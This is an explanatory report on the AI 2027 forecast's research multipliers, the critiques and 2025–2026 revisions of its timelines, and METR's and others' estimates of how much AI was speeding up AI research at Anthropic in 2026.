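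Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the superhuman AI researcher. The first extends the list of savings and gave 417, which they thought too high. The second starts with researchers who work 30 times faster on the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own working time. Extrapolating from informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut the researchers' productivity to 22 per cent. Thirty times 22 per cent is about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one, then reduce the result for lack of diversity to get 26. The third method adjusts a survey of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies and gives 24.

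The jump from 25 to 250 depends on a survey of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the judgement of its best one would progress about 3.25 times faster than a company where everyone had median judgement. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above a superhuman one, so the multiplier grows by 3.25 squared, or roughly 10. The final figure of 2,000 assumes another factor of 8. All four multipliers are therefore built from successive guesses and a little survey data, and critics have attacked them on several grounds.

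The 19 years come from the rule that each equal step in ability multiplies the total research needed by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field needs about 10 years of research at the 2025 pace to automate the median researcher, and 5 more to reach a superhuman one. That second step multiplies the total by 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice, from 15 to 33.75, which takes 18.75 more years. The result is very sensitive to the 5-year assumption. If that step takes 10 years, the next one takes 60 instead of 19.

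### From years of work to months

If the multiplier stayed at 25, the 19 years of work would take 19/25 of a year, or about nine months. But the simulation lets the multiplier rise exponentially, from 25 at the start of the leg to 250 at the end. After w years' worth of work it is:

multiplier = 25 × 10^(w/19)

The first year's worth of work takes about two weeks, and the nineteenth takes a day and a half. The first half of the job takes 2.7 months and the second half 0.9. Adding up all the pieces gives:

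time = 19 × (1 − 25/250) / (25 × ln 10) = 0.30 years, or 3.6 months

The same calculation for the next leg, with 95 years of work and a multiplier that rises from 250 to 2,000, gives 0.16 years, or 1.9 months. Five times as much work takes about half as long. Both results agree with the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland report from their simulation. (They depend on the multiplier rising with the amount of work done. If it rose exponentially with calendar time instead, the two legs would take about 2.3 and 1.4 months.)

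Suppose a follower on the same path is 3.6 months behind. It reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher just as the leader reaches the level of a superintelligent AI researcher, which puts the follower 19 years of human-only work behind. The leader takes another 1.9 months to reach superintelligence. In that time the follower completes only about 5.5 of those 19 years of work, so it is then roughly 108 years of human-only work behind, although the time lead is still 3.6 months.

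A full run of the simulation draws the human-only years for each leg at random from the whole distribution, instead of using the median, and repeats the calculation many times. This is why the range of dates is so wide. At the same multipliers, 2.3 human-only years of work between the second and third milestones would take about two weeks, and 380 years would take about six years. With the 60 years that follow from the less favourable assumption, the leg takes 11 months. The runaway is then much less sudden, and a follower 3.6 months behind would be less than one milestone behind when the leader finished the leg.

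The long delays also make the overall forecast later than its parts suggest. The median lengths of the three legs are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, which add up to about nine months and lead to December 2027, the date in the story. The median for the whole route is April 2028, because one very slow leg can delay a whole run, while a fast leg can save only a few months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also say they kept adjusting the forecast after fixing the story's dates.

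Professional forecasters from FutureSearch were more cautious. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. Three gave a median of one year for the next step, more than three times the simulation's 0.3 years. Both medians still imply very fast progress, but a small panel answering questions framed by someone else is only a modest check on the method.

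In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They defended relying on judgment, saying there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. The group has also published a new model to replace this one.

### What the followers can buy and learn

The forecast calculates each company's multiplier from its own best AI. A follower therefore speeds up its research only by building or stealing a better model. The forecast does not account for followers buying the leader's model.

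OpenBrain protects this advantage in the story by keeping Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research. But in July 2027 it starts to sell Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Start-ups, offices and ordinary users adopt it at once. A rival laboratory that wanted to automate its research would be another obvious customer, but no rival in the story uses the model to catch up. If rivals could do so, they could buy much of the help that DeepCent had to steal.

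OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself much more successfully than its algorithmic secrets. Its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The government demands security clearances in May 2027, and wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy in August. So followers learn a lot from OpenBrain while its multiplier is low, and DeepCent loses its source just as the multiplier reaches 25. This timing helps OpenBrain, because DeepCent is by then the slower company, and a stolen idea would save a slow follower far more calendar time than it would save a fast one.

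The size of the initial lead is also an assumption, and the group has since tried a smaller one. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals that are only one month behind going into 2027, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. At the multipliers in the takeoff forecast, even a rival one month behind on the same path still has about ten years of human-only work left when the leader reaches the level of a superintelligent AI researcher.

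## Criticism and revision of the AI 2027 research multipliers

In the forecast behind AI 2027, the research multiplier rises from 5 to 25, then 250, then 2,000. These numbers largely determine how much a follower loses by being a few months late. Critics have questioned how the forecasters arrived at them. The forecasters themselves moved their predicted dates several years later in December 2025, then moved them earlier again during 2026.

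### How the forecasters reached the four numbers

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure each multiplier against research done without AI newer than 2024. They hold a company's chips nearly fixed in this comparison, so that extra hardware doesn't count as help from AI.

AI 2027 supposes that the superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, but arrives at a multiplier of only 5 by combining guesses about how much computing power this would save. The factors are 1.5 to 3 for concentrating chips on one project, 1.2 to 2 for smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 for less waste, and 1.1 to 1.5 for more elaborate experiments, with a deduction of up to 20 per cent for shared blind spots. Multiplying the lowest guesses and taking the full deduction gives 1.9, and multiplying the highest with no deduction gives 18.

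The multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher combines gains of 7 for speed, 3 for number and 2.5 for judgement, less a deduction for lack of diversity. The 7 relies on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, who estimated how fast they could work with a tenth of their computing power. Their answers ranged from 20 to 100 per cent of their usual pace, with a median of 60 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the median to 40 per cent because research at the frontier needs more chips. Extrapolating from the individual answers instead would give about 3 to 30 in place of the 7.

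Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the 3 by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do, such as watching every experiment and stopping it once a better one was ready. The 2.5 comes from the survey of eight friends. Their median answer was that a company in which everyone matched its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one in which everyone matched its median researcher. The forecasters had expected 4. Because a real company already employs some of those best people, they counted only half of the 6.25-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2.5.

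The product after the deduction is 26, close to the 24 from the survey of five employees of frontier companies. The employees imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster. They estimated that overall progress would be between 1.5 and 20 times as fast, with a typical answer of 5. The forecasters doubled the typical answer, because algorithms account for only half of all progress, and multiplied the result by the same 2.5 for judgement.

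They were surprised that the two methods agreed so well. But both results include the eight friends' estimate of 2.5 for judgement, and without it both would be about 10. The agreement therefore gives some support to the estimates for speed and number, but none to the estimate for judgement.

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend even more on judgement, because speed and number no longer change between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume there is a lot of room for improvement beyond the best human researchers. They argue that the best humans don't seem to be clustered near an upper limit, and that somewhere among a thousand or a million Earths, somebody would probably need only a tenth as many experiments as our best researcher. This would correspond to the step from 25 to 250. For the last step, their method gives a factor of about 18, which they reduced to 8 because they expected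 diminishing returns.

### Objections to the multipliers

The later multipliers have almost no data behind them. Nobody has worked with a researcher far better than any human, so survey respondents can only compare human researchers, and the estimates have to assume that the same pattern continues beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this and call their polls "better than nothing". They also argue that the exact ceiling hardly matters, since the scenario would go much the same way if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. That is a fair defence of the 2,000 multiplier, but it doesn't support the 25 and 250 multipliers, which determine how fast the scenario moves when DeepCent is two or three months behind.

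The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 8 to 139 around the 26 and 5 to 112 around the 24. The simulation uses the single values 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 in every run and varies only the amount of work between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among the forecast's limitations and say they lacked the time to fix it. The published range of dates, though wide, therefore doesn't account for any uncertainty about the multipliers.

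The earlier formula shows how much this could matter. The leg from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher contains 19 years of human-only work, and takes about 3.6 months as the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. If both multipliers are one fifth as large, it rises from 5 to 50:

time = 19 × (1 − 5/50) / (5 × ln 10) = 1.5 years, or about 18 months

If the multiplier still rises tenfold, the leg takes 11 months when it starts at 8 and about 20 days when it starts at 139.

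The effect on a follower is just as large. When the leader completes the slower leg, a rival 3.6 months behind has about eight and a half years of human-only work left instead of 19. The rival also has much more time to hire people, copy ideas or steal a model before the leader finishes.

The FutureSearch forecasters disagreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland about the multipliers even more than their longer estimate for this leg suggests. They expected the leg to take a year instead of 0.3, although they thought it involved less work, with a median of 11.5 human-only years instead of 19. Dividing the work by the time gives an average multiplier of about 12 for FutureSearch and about 64 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The comparison is rough, because three people answered and the medians of two separate questions may not be consistent with each other. Still, it suggests that the outside forecasters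 expected a superhuman AI researcher to speed up research much less. Kokotajlo and Lifland published these figures beside their own estimates, which they did not change.

Another objection is that, by Amdahl's law, faster coding shortens only the part of research spent on coding. For saved time alone to make research five times as fast, coding would have to take up about 80 per cent of a research cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland already allow for this when they turn a hundredfold gain in coding into a fivefold gain in research. They also reply that the share of time a task takes today doesn't limit the gain, because an AI could also choose better experiments. If it picked experiments from which researchers learned three times as much, research would go three times as fast even if the experiments took just as long to run.

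The reply works in principle, but it doesn't support the multiplier of 5, because an AI that only codes well doesn't choose better experiments. That multiplier still depends on the list of guessed savings, and there is some reason to distrust such lists. A longer version of this one gave the rejected figure of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. The five employees' estimates of separate savings multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention both problems. The reply does apply to the later multipliers, but it makes them depend on research judgement, for which the evidence is eight people's opinions of their colleagues.

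In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticised another part of the project, the model that forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, partly for how much it assumes AI speeds up progress before AI can fully automate coding. These early speed-ups are small, but they bring forward the superhuman coder and all the later multipliers. One of the forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and promised to change the write-up, but still disagreed about method.

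### December 2025: later dates

The AI Futures Project replaced both models in December 2025, explaining that the old ones had overestimated how much early AI would speed up research. The old timelines model assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder would deliver half of that coder's speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder made research 5 times as fast, the halfway AI would make it √5, or about 2.2, times as fast, while much of the coding still needed people. The new model gives much lower speed-ups for AIs short of the superhuman coder. About half of the difference came from a bug in the old code, and the rest from an optimistic choice of curve.

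The old model had also ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the research effort, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, although each improvement should be harder to find than the last. The group wrote that it had not noticed this assumption.

With Lifland's settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the length of tasks AI can handle was assumed to grow. The new model predicted one in December 2031, between three and five years later. About two years of the five-year difference came from the weaker effect of early AI help. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and updated settings added about a year each.

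The new model also gave a lower probability of a runaway after full automation. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before if better research judgement is the only source of improvement. The group had replaced a guess about how fast AI judgement improves with an estimate based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. The result remained very uncertain, since doublings still sped up in 38 per cent of the simulations, and 17 per cent were at least as aggressive as AI 2027.

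The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the change in January 2026 as a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and put his own prediction at "around 2030". The team's opinions changed less than its model did, because 2027 had never been most members' central estimate. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 before publication and that others on the team had later dates. He suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

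### 2026: earlier dates again

When the group graded the scenario's predictions in 2026, it estimated that the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. But the speed-up from AI, the measure closest to the multipliers, was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted by then. Benchmark scores and data centre construction contributed more to the overall estimate.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) nonetheless moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its whole staff of human software engineers. The main evidence was the time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures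 it on coding tasks. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he considered necessary for an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change was a judgement about what the measurements meant, so new data only partly explains the earlier date.

By August, the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knew which horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to track how many times as fast a company's software engineers work with AI, and to extrapolate the amount above 1. If engineers work 1.4 times as fast, that amount is 0.4, and successive doublings take the total to 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2. They also extrapolated AI companies'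 revenue. Their dates moved only slightly earlier, but they felt somewhat more confident in them.

The large change came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which they calculated would be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

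All of the update's authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50 per cent. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Several methods contributed to the change:

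| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that each gain in general capability brings | July or December 2027 |
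| Keep only those runs of the existing model with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods use the same report on one company, so the dates confirm one another less than they appear to. The earliest date is the most fragile because it comes from a small and unusually fast set of simulations, in a model that had just failed to predict the event. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the dates became later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

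The update also does not forecast a multiplier of 25 in 2027. The newer definition of a superhuman AI researcher drops AI 2027's thirtyfold requirements for speed and number. Under it, a company's AIs qualify if, roughly, the company would choose them over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. AIs could meet this weaker requirement while speeding up research by a factor of much less than 25.

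### The dispute over the November update

Outsiders could not check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blacked out key parts of METR's report because they might help competitors. OpenAI published richer data later in the month and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Anthropic's AI may help its research more than OpenAI's does, but one company's result is a weak basis for a forecast about the whole field, especially when another company's result conflicts with it.

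Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that the extra computing power Anthropic uses for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. If so, the AI-driven part is smaller than 1.7. He also objected to the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. METR did not study this step, and people who expect slow progress usually think it requires data from other fields that is hard to collect. Faster research at Anthropic should not, on its own, change their minds. This objection weakens the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher less than it weakens the forecast of 35 to 65 per cent for all white-collar work.

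Tom Davidson of Forethought made a similar but not identical distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a speed-up of about 2 from added AI labour rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of chips holds research back, but that chips could still become the limit later. On that reading, the new evidence supports a multiplier of 2 but has little bearing on multipliers of 25 or 250.

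Others accepted the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people were starting to expect superintelligence that year. He was also puzzled that the report had changed anyone's views so much, since the companies had been describing much the same acceleration for months.

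Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the original AI 2027 scenario with figures from inside AI companies. In the scenario, AI can handle software tasks that take people months by late 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible assignments. He concluded that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times too long.

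Part of that discrepancy was foreseeable. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to a task, while a specialist could be up to ten times faster, and Naam grants that the AI 2027 forecasters expected a gap between benchmarks and real work. But even a factor of ten leaves most of the discrepancy unexplained. His figures are strong evidence against the scenario's depiction of AI working alone for months. They are weaker evidence against the speed-up of 1.7, because an AI that does thousands of 16-minute jobs a day can speed up research considerably while people still plan the work.

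The evidence so far covers only the smallest multipliers. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 a year later. Within 2026, the group's own assessment of actual progress went from far behind this schedule to five months ahead of it, which suggests that even a small multiplier is hard to measure. The estimate of 1.7 describes all AI progress, so the figure for algorithms alone would be somewhat higher, but still well short of the 5 that AI 2027 assigns to fully automated coding. Nobody has been able to test multipliers of 25, 250 or 2,000, because the systems they describe do not exist. A three-month lead is worth about five months of normal progress at a multiplier of 1.7 and would be worth more than 60 years at 250.

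## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024 (to merge code is to add it to the company's shared stock). By October, METR estimated, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. Discussions of the speed-up often mix up four quantities:

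- Code written is the number of lines that staff and their AI tools produce.
- A researcher's output is how much useful research one person gets done.
- A laboratory's pace is how fast its models improve. It depends on chips and data as well as people.
- AI's contribution is the part of that pace that the laboratory would lose if it gave up its AI tools. This is the research multiplier.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments and interpreting results. Each experiment takes an hour of each, so she finishes 20 a week. Then she gets an AI that writes code in practically no time. She asks it for eight times as much code as she used to write, including tests and charts she would never have written by hand. She now spends all 40 hours choosing experiments and interpreting results, so she finishes 40 a week. Her output has only doubled, even though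 she has eight times as much code. It can't rise further, however fast the AI codes, unless the AI also helps with the rest of her job or the extra code makes each experiment more useful.

Her laboratory may gain less than she does. If it has enough chips for only 30 experiments per researcher, AI makes it 1.5 times as fast. If it also acquires better training data, which alone would make it 1.2 times as fast, its measured pace rises by a factor of 1.8 (1.5 × 1.2), but AI accounts for only the factor of 1.5.

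### From eight times the code to one researcher's output

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its merged code. Tom's Hardware pointed out that all these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

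Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for one researcher. In a July 2026 note, Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI gives no help with the other half. The simplest standard formula in economics then gives:

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83. This is more than the doubling in the example because, in the formula, extra code can partly replace other work. For instance, a researcher who can build a test in minutes may not need to spend an afternoon thinking about which of two ideas is better.

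Nobody knows how well code can replace other work in AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values. He calls the ease of replacement σ. At σ = 0 code can't replace other work at all, and higher values mean that it can do so more easily. If AI makes coding g times as fast and researchers divide their time in the best way, then:

rise in output = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

rise in code = g^σ / (rise in output)^(σ−1)

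Kwa worked backwards from the eightfold rise in code to find g for each σ. With σ = 2, g is 4.8, which raises output by a factor of 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5, or 2.9, and code by a factor of 4.8² / 2.9, or about 8.

| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in one researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
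| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. When code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so producing eight times the code takes an enormous gain in coding speed, which frees many hours. A much smaller gain is enough when code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend nearly all their time coding. Kwa considers the first row implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 per cent of their time coding.

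At σ = 0, an eightfold rise in code is impossible in Kwa's model, because nobody would bother to write more than twice the old amount. But the researcher in the example wrote more than that, since the extra code took her no extra effort. Kwa's result therefore depends on people writing only code that is worth their time, and he admits that they may not. He has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He also notes that writing code with AI is fun, which might lead people to do too much of it.

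AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, one researcher's output rises by a factor of only 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He presents this as his opinion, notes that others at METR disagree, and adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

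To estimate how much faster researchers speed up a whole laboratory, Kwa borrows a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the laboratory's pace depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, a researcher speed-up of 2.83 makes the laboratory 1.77 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives about 1.66, and the lowest figure of 1.84 gives 1.4. Researchers would need to get 3.5 times as much done to double the laboratory's pace. The exponents are guesses too, but the calculation shows how Anthropic could produce eight times as much code without doubling its pace of research.

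### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. In a March 2026 survey, the median respondent said AI had quadrupled their output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

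By Greenblatt's rule, the laboratory would be 2.1 times as fast if every researcher's output rose fourfold, and 3.9 times as fast if it rose twelvefold. But in April, Anthropic wrote in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace. Either the rule is badly wrong or the staff overestimate how much research they get done.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint about the fourfold figure. It asks Anthropic to say whether its leaders believe the number, and suggests that an outside group run such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey in it was small, used coarse questions and provided little evidence about the level of risk. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports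 that METR considered the October polls, which were informal votes on Slack, very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

A well-known reason for this distrust is a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on their own tasks. According to the summary reproduced by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, AI made them 19 per cent slower, although they had expected to finish 24 per cent sooner. Even afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

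The 19 per cent figure is now out of date, because the tools have improved so much. METR struggled to repeat the trial, since many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 per cent of participants in the new study had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the new results are likely to be a lower bound on the speedup. The original trial is still a good reason to doubt developers' own estimates of the speedup, though these could now be either too high or too low.

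### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided the problem of adding up individual gains by measuring the pace of a whole laboratory from inside. It had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR interviewed about 15 key staff and examined data on benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

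The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a method from the research group Epoch AI for combining many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models had a large effect on the result. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Before METR included its newest data, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably describe one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise a steady rate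 of progress. The unreleased models make that description hard to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

Overall, most of the METR staff who worked on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a benchmark can check the answer.

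METR considered what besides AI could have caused the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. METR guessed this share from the data, interviews and surveys, and calls it very uncertain.

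The 80 per cent refers to the increase over the old pace. If the pace doubles and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The same calculation gives 1.7 for the benchmark estimate of 1.9.

METR's other analyses of the scores gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The last column of the table applies the 80 per cent figure to every result. METR did not intend the figure to be used this way, but the column shows how much depends on the choice of method.

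| Method | Acceleration | AI's contribution, if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.6) |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that rival companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so a comparison based on every company's scores understates Anthropic's progress. The first explanation supports the lower figure and the second supports the higher one, and the published evidence doesn't settle which is right.

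In interviews, staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting human researchers and rarely makes advances alone. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it had little confidence in that finding.

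### How far to trust the estimate

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

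Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. This is a serious weakness, because the public benchmark result doesn't identify causes, and so the case for the 80 per cent rests mostly on material that nobody outside the two organisations can examine. The hidden evidence isn't conclusive either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its own team disagreed about some of them.

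METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its chips between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

On the other hand, METR had criticised Anthropic in May, and it doesn't seem to have set out to find a large speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His agreement is slightly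 weaker evidence because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors.

The best objections concern other possible causes of the acceleration. A new training method, for example, can raise scores quickly even if people invented it without AI's help. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It traced this to laboratories' shift to training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and did not need to assume that researchers had become faster.

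Mythos Preview might be a similar case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that its jump could have come from an unusually large training run, since the model belongs to a new tier above Anthropic's earlier ones. If so, later models might fall back towards the old pace. The essay also suggests that Anthropic tunes its models to its in-house benchmarks, which would inflate Anthropic's version of the index. METR's findings count against the training-run explanation, because the training compute data showed no acceleration and the newest models kept up the faster rate. They don't rule out Tadepalli's objection that extra computing power for experiments explains part of the gain.

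METR lists further reasons why its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and models may have improved faster on those than on other tasks. But the index has sometimes understated real-world gains, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended.

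Fairly good evidence supports the claims that Anthropic's models improved faster in the year to October 2026 and that AI contributed. A contribution of about 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate, but a true value of 1.3, or one well above 2, would not be surprising.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's public statements differ less from METR's than their more cautious tone suggests. A twofold speedup in research gets so much attention because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. In its August risk report, as described by Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It had become less sure of this because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests.

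METR saw a private version in which, Brinsa recounts, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

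In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more but did not accept that AI had caused a sustained doubling. Six weeks later, METR put the total acceleration at a factor of about two. If only 80 per cent of that acceleration was due to AI, METR's central figure for AI's contribution is also below two. The two estimates are consistent if AI's contribution was a factor of between 1.5 and 2.

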